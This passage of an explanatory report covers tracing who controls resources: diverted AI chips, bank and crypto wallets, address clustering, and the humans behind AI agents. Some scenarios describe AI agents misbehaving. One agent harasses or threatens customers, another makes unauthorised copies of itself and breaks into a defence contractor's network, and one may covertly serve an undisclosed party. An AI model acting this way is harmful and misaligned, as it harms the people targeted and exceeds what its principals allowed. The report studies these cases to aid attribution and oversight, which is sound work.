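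The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* mentions the Alibaba company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, but describes its dealings with the subsidiary only as "a financial arrangement". This phrase could cover anything from an equipment loan to the rental of a whole data centre.

The Straits Times reports that a former managing director held that post and a directorship from March to November 2023, but the company says she left on 30 August 2025. The company did not reply when the newspaper asked what role she had before leaving. If she kept giving instructions during the 21 months between those dates, the list of directors would have omitted someone with real authority. Emails and payment approvals should show those instructions. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that US intelligence agencies believe she was a Chinese intelligence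 asset. That is a second-hand account of a belief, and even if it were true, it would not show where any chips went.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. It has since asked Nvidia for sales records, conducted interviews and checked a site, according to CBS News, which reports no findings. One site visit could cover only a small part of the business. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips if each cost $40,000 including its share of the server, which is only a guess. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed shows that someone had doubts by June 2025, but a supplier may drop a customer as a precaution.

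On 23 November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List: its parent, Swiftdata; four subsidiaries; and Apex. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, the government had to name each subsidiary it wanted to cover. The listing date is a poor guide to when the evidence became convincing, because the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that other agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed "for months" but that the decision belonged to Commerce.

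Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export rules. On 12 November it said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and that the firm would inventory all its chips. If an independent count matched Nvidia's sales records chip by chip, large-scale diversion would be very hard to believe.

Counting the chips would not show who had been using them. If a Chinese company had rented most of Megaspeed's capacity since 2023, the bureau might see a violation even if every chip was in its rack in Malaysia. Megaspeed could then respond, like other operators, that nobody had told it the 2023 control covered rentals.

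### Checking customers

Identifying who controls remotely used compute usually starts with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A cloud provider should ask a large customer for its legal name, headquarters, ultimate parent and beneficial owners. It should also ask who will submit the jobs, whether the customer will resell capacity, and whether it trains or supplies models for anyone else. The provider can then compare the answers with the bank account used to pay the bills and the locations people log in from.

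A customer's written answers prove only what it claimed on a particular date. A front company can truthfully describe its own shareholders and leave out the company it is working for. The answers are still useful, because a customer that lied will find it harder to claim later that the arrangement was an innocent misunderstanding.

Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the United States allows exports of certain chips to China only if the recipient runs rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Without these checks, a permitted Chinese buyer could rent its machines to a blacklisted company.

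### Checking where the chips are

Inspectors test for diversion by comparing the chips in a building with a list of those that should be there. They should take serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records and ask to see particular chips, because recording only what is on the racks would not reveal a missing one.

A random sample can be enough. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 5 per cent of them abroad. If *f* is the missing fraction and the inspector asks for *n* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

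$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

The arithmetic holds only if the operator cannot prepare for the visit. With a week's notice, the operator might borrow chips from another site, so inspectors should visit all of a company's sites on the same day or seal the machines they have seen. They should also read the number from the chip electronically, because a label on a server's case proves little about what is inside.

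Location verification can repeat part of this check between visits. A trusted computer sends a chip a random challenge, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* that the exchange takes sets a maximum distance:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

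The location test fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another machine in Kuala Lumpur to respond in the chip's place. It also doesn't detect remote use, so a chip in Malaysia will pass even while a customer in Shenzhen is using it.

New reporting duties may give investigators better lists to check against. The remote-access rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the date. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

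### Power and usage records

Import and power figures are most useful together. An H100 needs perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts when busy. If a company imported 10,000 and its electricity meters never show more than 3 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, switched off or somewhere else. A 14-megawatt load is weaker evidence that the chips are there and in use, since older or less efficient machines could be using the power.

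Power use is a poor way to find data centres that might exceed the remote-access limit. By the same estimate, 758 H100s draw only about 1 megawatt, so a site of that size can now need a licence. The bureau's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

Usage records are the only direct evidence of who is using the chips. Login records show where people connected from, although a VPN can disguise this. Job records show when they worked and how many chips they used. The investigator should also find out where the finished models went, because the company that receives them is often the one that wanted the chips.

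Suppose a Singapore company with 12 employees and no products of its own rents 900 H100s. It should be able to explain what it is training and who is paying for the compute. If it says the models are for its own research, but each one goes to a server in Hangzhou within an hour of completion, the investigator should find out who owns the server.

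## Who controls money: tests based on transfers

A front company that rents chips for a hidden user has to get the money from somewhere, so its payments may lead to the user even if its share register and job logs do not. The transfer test looks for the party in control of money by asking four questions:

1. Who can move it?
2. Whose refusal would stop a move?
3. Who gains when it moves?
4. On whose instructions did past moves take place?

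Bank records or a wallet's settings often show who can move the money and who can block a transfer. It is easy to find out who gains from a transfer but hard to interpret that gain, because people can gain without having control. A shop, for example, gains from every sale but doesn't control its customers' accounts. Instructions leave the least evidence, especially when given by phone, but they may be the only evidence of control by someone like Marsh, who can run a company without signing anything.

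### A bank account with a nominee signatory

Suppose Larkfield also has an ordinary bank account, and Pell is its only signatory.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can move the money? | Pell, and anyone who has her online banking password | Signature card, login records |
| Whose refusal stops a move? | Pell's or the bank's, and in practice Marsh's | Cancelled and rejected payments |
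| Who gains? | The payees, and anyone they pass the money to | Statements, the payees' own accounts |
| Who gave the instructions? | Marsh | Emails, call records, drafts of payment orders |

A bank that asked only who can move the money would record Pell as the controller. Suppose an investigator finds that Pell made 40 payments in a year and received a message from Marsh shortly before 38 of them. Like Pell's signatures, that pattern would fit whether Marsh was a trusted subordinate or a hidden controller, so the investigator should look for payments Pell objected to and check whether she made them anyway.

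Freezing the account can also produce evidence of who controls it. If the bank blocks a payment and Marsh rings to complain within the hour, he will have to explain how he knew about the block.

Lawyers distinguish more sharply between a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. Its non-binding *Report on Control of Digital Assets* (March 2026) describes how people control such assets in practice, to help courts identify the owners. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), the taskforce says that knowing the password to a bank account does not give someone genuine control. The money is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and deleting the account entry does not cancel the debt. A private key, the secret number that signs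 payments from a wallet, does give genuine control, because its holder can move the money whatever a court decides.

An investigator should not dismiss the password too quickly, because someone with Pell's password could empty the account this afternoon and Larkfield might wait months to recover the money. It is safer to record both that the password holder can move the money and that the bank or a court may be able to reverse the transfer.

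### The legal definition for digital assets

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states adopt individually. Its section 12-105 defines control of a "controllable electronic record", a category that includes bitcoin. The benefit of such a record can be as simple as the power to spend it, as IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) explains. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), gives a person control if the record or the system that holds it provides all of these:

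- the power to take substantially all the benefit of the record
- the exclusive power to prevent others from taking substantially all the benefit
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else
- a ready way to identify the person as having these powers, such as a name, an account number or a cryptographic key.

Two people can share an "exclusive" power here. Each payment from Larkfield's wallet needs both Pell's key and Marsh's, and the section probably gives both of them control. But if Marsh had an emergency key that let him move the money alone, while Pell still needed him, she would no longer have control in law, even though she still had her key.

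Another exception concerns the person who transferred the asset. Suppose a borrower pledges bitcoin to a lender and puts it in a wallet that needs both their keys. The lender lacks control, because it can act only if the borrower acts too. If they give a third key to an independent custodian and let any two keys move the bitcoin, the lender should have control, because it and the custodian can act without the borrower.

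The section also presumes that someone who has the powers to exclude others and to transfer has them exclusively. Without this presumption, a key holder would have to prove that nobody else had a copy of the key, which would be hard because copying a key doesn't change the original.

A hidden controller can fall outside this definition. If Pell held both keys and acknowledged that she held them for Marsh, he would have control through her. But the section does not require her to acknowledge this, and if she said nothing, Marsh could not claim control by this route, even if she always obeyed him. That is a reasonable rule for lenders, who want to know their rights before they lend. For an investigator, an acknowledgement is good evidence of control, but the lack of one is not evidence either way.

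### Shared keys, limits and delays

Many wallets have *n* keys and need any *k* of them to approve a payment. Anyone who wants to block a payment must hold enough keys to leave fewer than *k* for everyone else, which takes

$$n-k+1$$

keys. In a 2-of-3 wallet, two keys move the money and two block it, so a person with one key can do neither alone. In a 3-of-5 wallet, both numbers are three.

| Wallet | Keys to move money | Keys to block it | Keys to block it after one is lost |
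|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody can move the money |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A lost key gives each remaining holder more power to block transfers. If two keys to a 3-of-5 wallet disappear, the other three holders must all agree to move the money, and any one of them can freeze it. The investigator should therefore check when each key was last used to sign something.

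Suppose Marsh holds two keys to a 3-of-5 wallet, and three other people hold one each. He can't move the money or block a payment alone, but he needs only one of the others to join him, while the others can act without him only if all three agree. The Banzhaf index, the measure of voting power described earlier, gives him half the power with two-fifths of the keys. If one of the three is his sister, he may have all the power in practice, because her key would give him the three he needs.

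The arithmetic depends on who has each key, and five names on a list do not prove that five people have one each. Marsh might have generated all five keys on his laptop and kept copies. Some companies also split a single key into shares that together produce one signature. The blockchain, the public record of transactions, then shows an ordinary one-key wallet, and only the company's own records show how many people had to approve.

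Other wallets are programs that run on a blockchain, and these programs may let an administrator replace the key holders or rewrite the rules. This is the fifth power from the start of this report, and it can matter more than the signing keys. If Marsh can replace any signer overnight, the signers of a 3-of-5 wallet control the money only as long as he doesn't object. A few wallets have no administrator, or have keys that no human can access.

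Spending limits let someone move small amounts without further approval. If each of Larkfield's five agents can spend $2,000 a day, together they can spend $300,000 in a 30-day month. A limit that resets daily is a weak restraint unless somebody reviews the payments. Under section 12-105, a power can still be exclusive even if the system limits its use.

With a time delay, a payment waits perhaps 48 hours before it goes through, and a guardian may be able to cancel it during that time. The guardian can block payments but not make them. An investigator should check whether the guardian has ever cancelled a payment and who can shorten the delay, since a guardian with only five minutes to object has very little power.

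### Small test payments

A European Union regulation applies to companies that handle crypto-assets for customers. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-hosted wallet (one whose user keeps the keys) or receives more than €1,000 from one, the company must take "adequate measures" to assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet's address.

One method is a small test payment, sometimes called a Satoshi test after bitcoin's smallest unit. The company picks an exact amount, such as 0.00001372 bitcoin, and asks the customer to send it from the address within the hour. If the payment arrives, somebody who can sign for the address received the request and complied. An honest customer can still fail, because Bitcoin wallets usually contain many addresses and often select automatically which ones to pay from.

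The test does not show who directs the signer. A company that tested Larkfield's wallet would learn that both keys were available that day, but not that one signer works for the other. A customer could also ask a friend to send the payment from the friend's wallet. And someone with permission to spend $50 a day could pass the test for a wallet that holds $5 million.

A company can learn more by repeating the test without warning. Suppose a customer who claims to hold the only key answers in two minutes the first time, but the next time says a colleague is on a plane. The company now knows that somebody else has to approve payments, and can ask who.

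### Following past transfers

A wallet's first funding often helps show who controls it, because whoever sets up a wallet has to put something in it. On Ethereum and similar networks, users pay fees in the network's own currency, so a new wallet that has received only dollar-linked tokens usually cannot send them until it gets some of that currency. People who carefully hide their link to the main payment sometimes forget to hide where the fee money came from. If it came from Marsh's account at an exchange, the exchange can probably identify him from its customer records.

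Later fees can show who keeps a wallet running. If one account has topped up 12 supposedly unrelated wallets, each within minutes of running out, an investigator should ask the account's owner why. The times of a wallet's payments may also help identify who controls it, since people tend to sleep at the same hours each night. Payment times are less useful when an AI agent uses the wallet, because the agent can pay at any hour.

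Round trips are payments that return to the person who ordered them. Suppose Larkfield pays a consultant $200,000, and three days later the consultant pays $190,000 to a company that Marsh owns. This could be a coincidence or the repayment of a debt. If the same thing happens every month and the consultant always keeps 5 per cent, that 5 per cent looks like a commission for passing the money along.

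The final recipient is harder to establish when money from several sources has mixed. Suppose a wallet holds $900 from strangers, then receives $100 from Larkfield and sends $100 to Marsh. There are at least three conventions for deciding how much of Larkfield's money reached him:

| Convention | Larkfield's money that reached Marsh |
|---|---|
| The oldest money leaves first | $0 |
| The newest money leaves first | $100 |
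| Every payment contains a proportional share | $10 |

No experiment can show which of these tracing conventions is correct, so a report should name the one it uses. If another convention would change the finding, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a message in which Marsh asks for exactly $100.

Some cryptocurrency systems hide this history altogether. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) notes that they can conceal the details of a transaction or the identity of the controller, which limits what anyone can prove without the controller's cooperation. In these cases, a seized phone may give an investigator more evidence than the blockchain does.

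### Grouping Bitcoin addresses

One person may use hundreds of Bitcoin addresses, so investigators try to group addresses by who controls them. A Bitcoin payment spends whole amounts received earlier, much as a shopper hands over whole banknotes. Someone who received 0.6 bitcoin at one address and 0.5 at another can combine them to pay 1 bitcoin, and the remaining 0.1, less a fee, normally comes back as change. Each of the two amounts is an input to the transaction and needs a signature from its own key. Under the common-input rule, also called the multi-input heuristic, investigators infer that one party controls every address that supplies an input to the same transaction.

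The rule can also link addresses indirectly. If addresses A and B supply inputs to one transaction, and B and C supply inputs to another, all three go into one cluster. An investigator who learns the name of C's owner from an exchange then has a name for A and B as well.

The chains also spread mistakes. In a CoinJoin, several strangers combine their payments in one transaction to make it harder to see who paid whom. Each signs only for their own money, but the rule treats them all as one party and joins their other addresses too. If one participant's cluster has 1,000 addresses and another's has 5,000, one joint transaction creates 5 million false pairs of addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters can lead to false convictions and missed ones.

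A correct cluster can also mislead an investigator. An exchange may gather thousands of customers' deposits in one transaction. The rule then correctly assigns all the deposit addresses to the exchange, but this doesn't show that the customers know each other.

A simple way to find weak links is to delete each transaction in turn and rerun the clustering rule. If a suspect's address drops out of the cluster when one transaction is deleted, the investigator should examine that transaction closely. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check. Its method trains a neural network to place addresses from the same cluster close together, then looks for clusters that contain widely separated groups and suggests where to split them. The training clusters come from the ordinary rules, so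 the network has probably learned some of their errors. A flagged link should be checked again, but the flag does not prove that two people were involved.

Investigators can also link addresses that use the same public key, the published counterpart of a private key. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) says that this method, called KeyLinker, cannot produce false merges because cryptography proves that the keys are identical. But identical keys don't prove that one person controls the addresses, because two people can hold copies of the same private key. A shared wallet and one signer's personal address can also use the same public key, so the method would go wrong if it treated the wallet as that signer's property. It finds nothing when a careful user creates a new key for every payment.

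### How often the common-input rule is wrong

The common-input rule has no reliable general error rate, mainly because researchers seldom know who controls a set of addresses. In 2015, however, a researcher named Nick tested clustering methods on 37,585 wallets whose contents had leaked through a security flaw in a lightweight Bitcoin program. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), the rule can identify more than 69 per cent of the addresses in wallets of this type. That figure does not measure how often the rule adds a stranger's address.

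The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Suppose a suspect has ten addresses, and a rule produces a cluster containing seven of them and three that belong to a stranger. The cluster includes 70 per cent of the suspect's addresses, and 30 per cent of the addresses in it are wrong. But if the investigator counts pairs of addresses, 21 of the cluster's 45 pairs wrongly link the suspect to the stranger, an error rate of 47 per cent.

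Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) note in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* that police forces widely rely on the rule, though few researchers have tested it against reliable data. They built a reusable framework that scores the rule on nine established measures, which should make it harder to report only the most favourable score.

Commercial tracing companies combine clustering rules with other information. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg) compared the attributions of Chainalysis, the market leader, with data from three illicit services that the authorities had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Thomson Reuters, apparently describing this study, gives false-positive rates of 0.01, 0.15 and 0.11 per cent. If these are shares of the addresses that Chainalysis attributed, the highest rate means 15 wrong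 attributions in every 10,000.

Those rates are low, but they concern Chainalysis's data and not the common-input rule alone. They also come from large criminal services, which leave far more transactions to study than one person's wallet does. They exclude addresses the company missed, and Thomson Reuters says the industry is criticised more for such omissions. An investigator could therefore have good reason to trust a Chainalysis label on an address, but much less reason to believe that an unlabelled address is unconnected to the service.

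### Innocent explanations

Many honest arrangements produce the same transfers as hidden control, so an investigator should try to explain the payments in other ways before naming a controller.

| Explanation | Why it can look like control | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The lender supplies the first money, and money later flows back | Interest, repayment dates, and whether the lender chose the payees |
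| Gift | One person supplied everything in the account | Whether the giver had any say afterwards |
| Custody | The custodian can move or block all the money | Whether it acts without its client's instructions |
| Payment for services | The supplier gains from every transfer | Whether the work exists and the price is normal |
| Coercion | The signer pays whenever someone else demands it | Threats, a sudden change in payments, an early complaint |

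Loans are difficult cases because lenders often impose real restrictions. A ban on dividends, like the bank's veto over selling Larkfield's chips, gives the lender power over one kind of decision but not control of the whole account.

On most blockchains anyone can send tokens to any address without the recipient's permission, so a payment from a criminal to Larkfield's wallet does not by itself connect the two. Someone who wanted to embarrass Marsh could arrange such a payment for a few dollars. What Larkfield did with the money afterwards is better evidence, although if Larkfield left it untouched, that may only mean nobody noticed it.

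An investigator who looks only at who holds the keys can misidentify who controls the money. An exchange with 100,000 customers holds the keys to all their money, but each customer decides when to spend their own share. The exchange records customers' orders internally, and these orders may never appear on the blockchain. If the internal records show a payment that no customer ordered, the exchange may have used its customers' money as its own.

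Service companies can make unrelated customers look linked. Some pay network fees for thousands of customers' wallets, so a shared fee payer is much weaker evidence of common control if it is one of these companies than if it has only ever paid for 12 wallets.

When someone is coerced into making transfers, the transfer test may correctly identify who is in control but still mislead a court about who is to blame. If a man threatens his elderly father into signing away his savings, the son directs the payments but the father signs them all. The bank's records might show 20 years of small bill payments followed by six large transfers in a month. A willing nominee might later claim to have been coerced to avoid punishment, so the investigator should check whether the signer was paid and whether they had a safe chance to tell anyone.

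### An AI persona with a wallet

The same four questions apply when an AI agent appears to own the money. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes agents that hold wallets, buy data and sign transactions under authority delegated by a person or institution. In Gong's account, that person or institution is still the legal principal. An investigator therefore has reason to look for a principal, but still has to work out which of the parties around the agent it is.

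Suppose an AI persona called Juniper posts jokes on social media and advertises a wallet. Strangers send it $300,000 in tokens, and Juniper announces that it will buy a forest. Any payment from the wallet requires two of three keys. Juniper's developer holds two, and the company that supplies the wallet software holds the third. The developer can therefore move the money alone and block any payment, while the company and Juniper can do neither.

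The developer's record of purchases is better evidence of who controls the money than his claim that he only carries out Juniper's wishes. If Juniper asked for 40 purchases and he made only the 11 that raised the price of tokens he owned, he has been choosing how to spend the money and gaining from his choices.

If the developer had made all 40 transfers Juniper requested, the record alone would not show who was deciding, just as Pell's signatures do not. But Juniper cannot remove its developer, whereas Marsh can remove Pell. The developer may also be able to rewrite Juniper's instructions shortly before it makes a request, so the investigator should compare the dates of his edits with the dates of the 40 requests.

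## Finding the person or company behind an AI agent

Juniper's developer is easy to find because he holds two of the keys to its wallet. Many agents have no wallet, and the people who deal with them see only an email address, a username or a burst of traffic from a cloud company's computers. If an agent makes 600 false bookings at a restaurant in one night, the owner knows what happened but not whom to contact.

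Some company can probably identify the person behind an AI agent, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is split between parties. When an agent makes bookings at a restaurant, the restaurant has the bookings and the company that runs the agent's model has the account details, but neither can see the other's records. An investigator has to join the two, either with a label that the agent carried from the start or by tracing the agent afterwards.

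### The parties and their records

An agent usually consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its tasks, carries out its commands and returns the results. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists four parties that shape what an agent does: the company that trains the model, the host that runs it, the developer who adds prompts and tools, and the user who types a request. An investigator also needs to look for the operator, which may be none of these four, and for any other agent that started this one.

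| Party | Records it probably has | How an investigator gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Customer accounts if it also hosts the model; otherwise perhaps only licences | Voluntary help, or a court order |
| Hosting provider | Requests and answers, times, session numbers, the paying account | Voluntary help, or a court order |
| Application developer | Prompts, tool settings, customer list | Contract rights, or a court order |
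| Operator | Standing instructions, activity logs, passwords, bills | A court order or search, once someone has named it |
| User | Their own messages and whatever the agent delivered | An interview, a court order or a seized device |
| Parent agent | None of its own, since its history is on somebody's computer | A request to whoever runs that computer |

One company may fill several rows, as OpenAI does when it tests its own agents, but the rows can also belong to parties with no connection to each other. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who is using it. A hosting company that rents out access to the same model has an account for every customer, so the investigator should find out who hosted the model before spending much time on who trained it.

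A US court can use the CLOUD Act to order an American host to hand over logs stored abroad, as it can with data-centre records. But legal orders take time, and the host may delete its logs after a few weeks. The investigator's first letter should therefore ask the host to preserve the records, even if the investigator has no right to see them yet.

The person who typed the last request isn't always the principal. In one example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a traveller tells an airline's agent to book a flight for under $300. The traveller chose the flight, but the airline deployed the agent, so in law the traveller is probably a customer dealing with the airline. Instructions from the host and developer can also override a user's request, which leaves some users with very little control.

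### Five questions about control

1. Who set the goal?
2. Who can change or stop the agent?
3. Who holds its credentials, meaning the passwords and keys it uses?
4. Who pays for its computing?
5. Who receives its output?

Suppose a hotel chain hires a marketing agency to improve its reviews, and the agency's AI agent starts threatening guests who leave bad ones. The hotel asked for better reviews and the agency wrote the instructions, but neither may have mentioned threats. Chocron and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers, a method the company didn't choose. In the hotel case, dated copies of the agent's instructions would help show where the threats came from, particularly if someone at the agency added "be much firmer" the day before the first one.

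The agency can stop the agent by switching it off, the hotel by cancelling the contract, and the host by closing the account. Someone who wants the threats to end tonight should contact all three. For attribution, it matters more who has changed the agent's behaviour before, and at whose request.

Credentials are useful leads but can point to the wrong person. The threats came from the hotel's email account, but anyone with the password could have sent them without using the agent. An agent may also use a stolen password, in which case the account's owner is another victim.

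The investigator can trace the AI bill to a card or bank account, then follow the money as before. But the agency may pay the bill and charge the hotel later, and some operators use free trials or stolen cards. The agent's output may also go to someone who appears nowhere else in the evidence. If a rival hotel gets a copy of the agent's report every morning, the agent may be serving someone other than its stated operator, and the investigator will need a different set of checks.

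When the answers about who controls an agent conflict, who sets the agent's goals and who can change or stop it should count most, because someone can pay the bill or receive the output without having any say in what it does.

### Identifying an agent in advance

Agents would be much easier to trace if each one had an identifier, like a car's number plate. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding". Somebody verifies the identity of the person or company, then ties it to the agent or to particular actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and reveal it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

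An agent ID would be a unique number, like a license plate, for one running copy of an agent. Each copy needs its own number because two copies of the same model can work for different people. The ID could also record the agent's permissions or who had inspected it.

"Know your agent" checks would extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks to software. A business dealing with an agent would ask who authorised it and what limits they set. Gong notes that in conventional finance, an agent can't become a customer until an institution opens an account and screens whoever is behind the agent. On a public blockchain, an agent can start trading from a new address without either step. The checks will therefore be weaker on public blockchains, where investigators most need them, than at banks that already know their customers.

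The organizations that verify who is behind an agent also need to be checked. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A registry of agents that earned its money from registration fees would have the same incentive to skip checks.

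### How the name gets lost

An ID shows which agent acted, but the investigator also needs to know who authorized it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes giving each agent a short-lived digital credential for a single task. The credential identifies the agent, the person it is acting for and the task. It works only with a secret key that the program surrounding the agent keeps, so a thief who copied the credential alone could not use it.

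Finding the person behind an agent is fairly simple when that person gives one agent one task. Suppose instead that Marsh tells a Larkfield agent to find tenants. The agent hires a second company's agent to check a tenant's credit. That second agent buys a report from a third company, whose agent sends a fourth company's agent to collect the data. The fourth agent makes so many requests that it knocks a public company register offline. The register's operator can see only the fourth agent. Each company may know only the customer immediately before it, so an investigator would need records from all of them to trace the requests back to Marsh.

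A small loss at each hand-off adds up. If each one keeps the original person's name with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the name survives *n* hand-offs with probability

$$p^n$$

At 95 per cent reliability, it survives ten hand-offs only 60 per cent of the time.

Chan and colleagues warn that commonly used login tokens, which follow a standard called OAuth, can't link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Silverlock points to an extension of OAuth that can list each earlier actor inside the token. The two accounts are compatible, because the list helps only if every service in the chain supports it and the server that issues each new token copies the list into it.

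Even a complete list doesn't settle who is responsible. Marsh had never heard of the data collector, and the collector's operator could have limited how fast it made requests. The register would have a much better complaint against that operator than against Marsh.

A token also works poorly when an agent serves several people at once. Silverlock describes a shared workspace in which Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If the agent reads the figures for Alice and later repeats them to Bob, it is unclear whose instruction it was following. He doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete system for such cases.

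Better logs would solve part of the problem. Silverlock recommends recording the task, the person who started it, the agent acting, what it did and the result. The record should separate reading from changing or deleting, since an agent that read 10,000 files is a very different problem from one that altered them. It should also come from the systems around the agent, because the agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what it did. Anyone who could manipulate its actions could probably manipulate its explanation too.

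### Thin identity

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use "thin" identification to mean tying every AI action to a human principal, and compare it with know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They use "thick" identification to mean telling agents apart as separate actors with stable goals of their own, and think the law will eventually need both kinds. But an investigator who wants a person to question or sue needs only thin identification.

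A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to her door because her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist. One of the AI agents that approved the new connections gave a name and build number, but nobody admits to running it.

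The FBI easily found the householder, but nobody can establish whether the agent that approved the connection was one of hers or belonged to a mapping service that her agents had consulted. Without knowing this, an investigator might blame her for another customer's agent or blame the service for one of her agents.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to that company, so anyone with the certificate could find the owners. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to set up A-corps voluntarily, and they discuss making them compulsory.

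The certificate would be more useful than an email address, but it would lead only to the registered owner. If Larkfield were an A-corp, the certificate would lead to Pell, and the investigator would still have to find Marsh. Certificates would also do little about an agent that acted without one. The law could void a contract made by an uncertified agent, but it couldn't undo a break-in that way.

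### Tracing an agent afterwards

Chocron and colleagues tested a way to find an agent that has no ID, as long as it is still active and another company hosts its model. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts something distinctive in text the agent is about to read. The agent's next request includes that text, so the host logs it next to an account number. The investigator tells the host what to look for and roughly when, and the host searches its records.

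The simplest marker is a random code, such as a reference number in a customer-service message. In the tests, the host's search found every code planted in a conversation or in a server's reply. But some agents summarise a page or transcribe a call before passing it to the model, which can unintentionally destroy the code. A careful criminal could rewrite all incoming text to remove any codes.

The researchers therefore also tried markers that depend on meaning or style, such as a particular mix of topic and tone. Each feature is common on its own, so the investigator secretly picks several, and the host looks for sessions that contain most of them. Chocron and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 synthetic conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent that attempted fifteen purpose-built hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five features. A match required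 at least three of them in the conversations and at least four in the other two tests.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features, but not which ones the investigator chose, and alters every one it finds. This defeats the method in most conversations. In a separate test with nine features, however, rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28 per cent of the names of people, places and organisations. An operator can instead discard any message that looks as if it might contain a marker. At the settings the researchers chose,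 this discarded 84 per cent of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

If 10,000 conversations were under way at the host when the agent read the marked text, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would mean the search returned about 150 unrelated conversations along with the right one. A stricter test with nine features wrongly matched 0.2 per cent, or about 20 conversations in 10,000, but found only 79 per cent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for someone to review, and closing an account because of a single match would be reckless.

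Repeating the five-feature test with fresh markers should reduce false matches. If the errors were independent, only two or three innocent accounts out of 10,000 would match twice, while the right account would match twice about 93 per cent of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because some people naturally use many of the features in their writing.

The experiments were also easier than real-world use would be. A small language model wrote the conversations, and the researchers didn't test the method on any AI company's live service. For the hacking exercises, they measured false matches on only 150 sessions, so one more error would raise the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

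Even a reliable version would miss an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. The investigator also has to ask the right host and guess where the agent will go next. If the agent has already stopped, it is too late to plant a marker, but the host could search its logs for any long, unusual passage that the agent is known to have read. The restaurant's automatic reply to the false bookings might work, if it included the booking numbers and the host still had the logs.

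### The attack on Hugging Face

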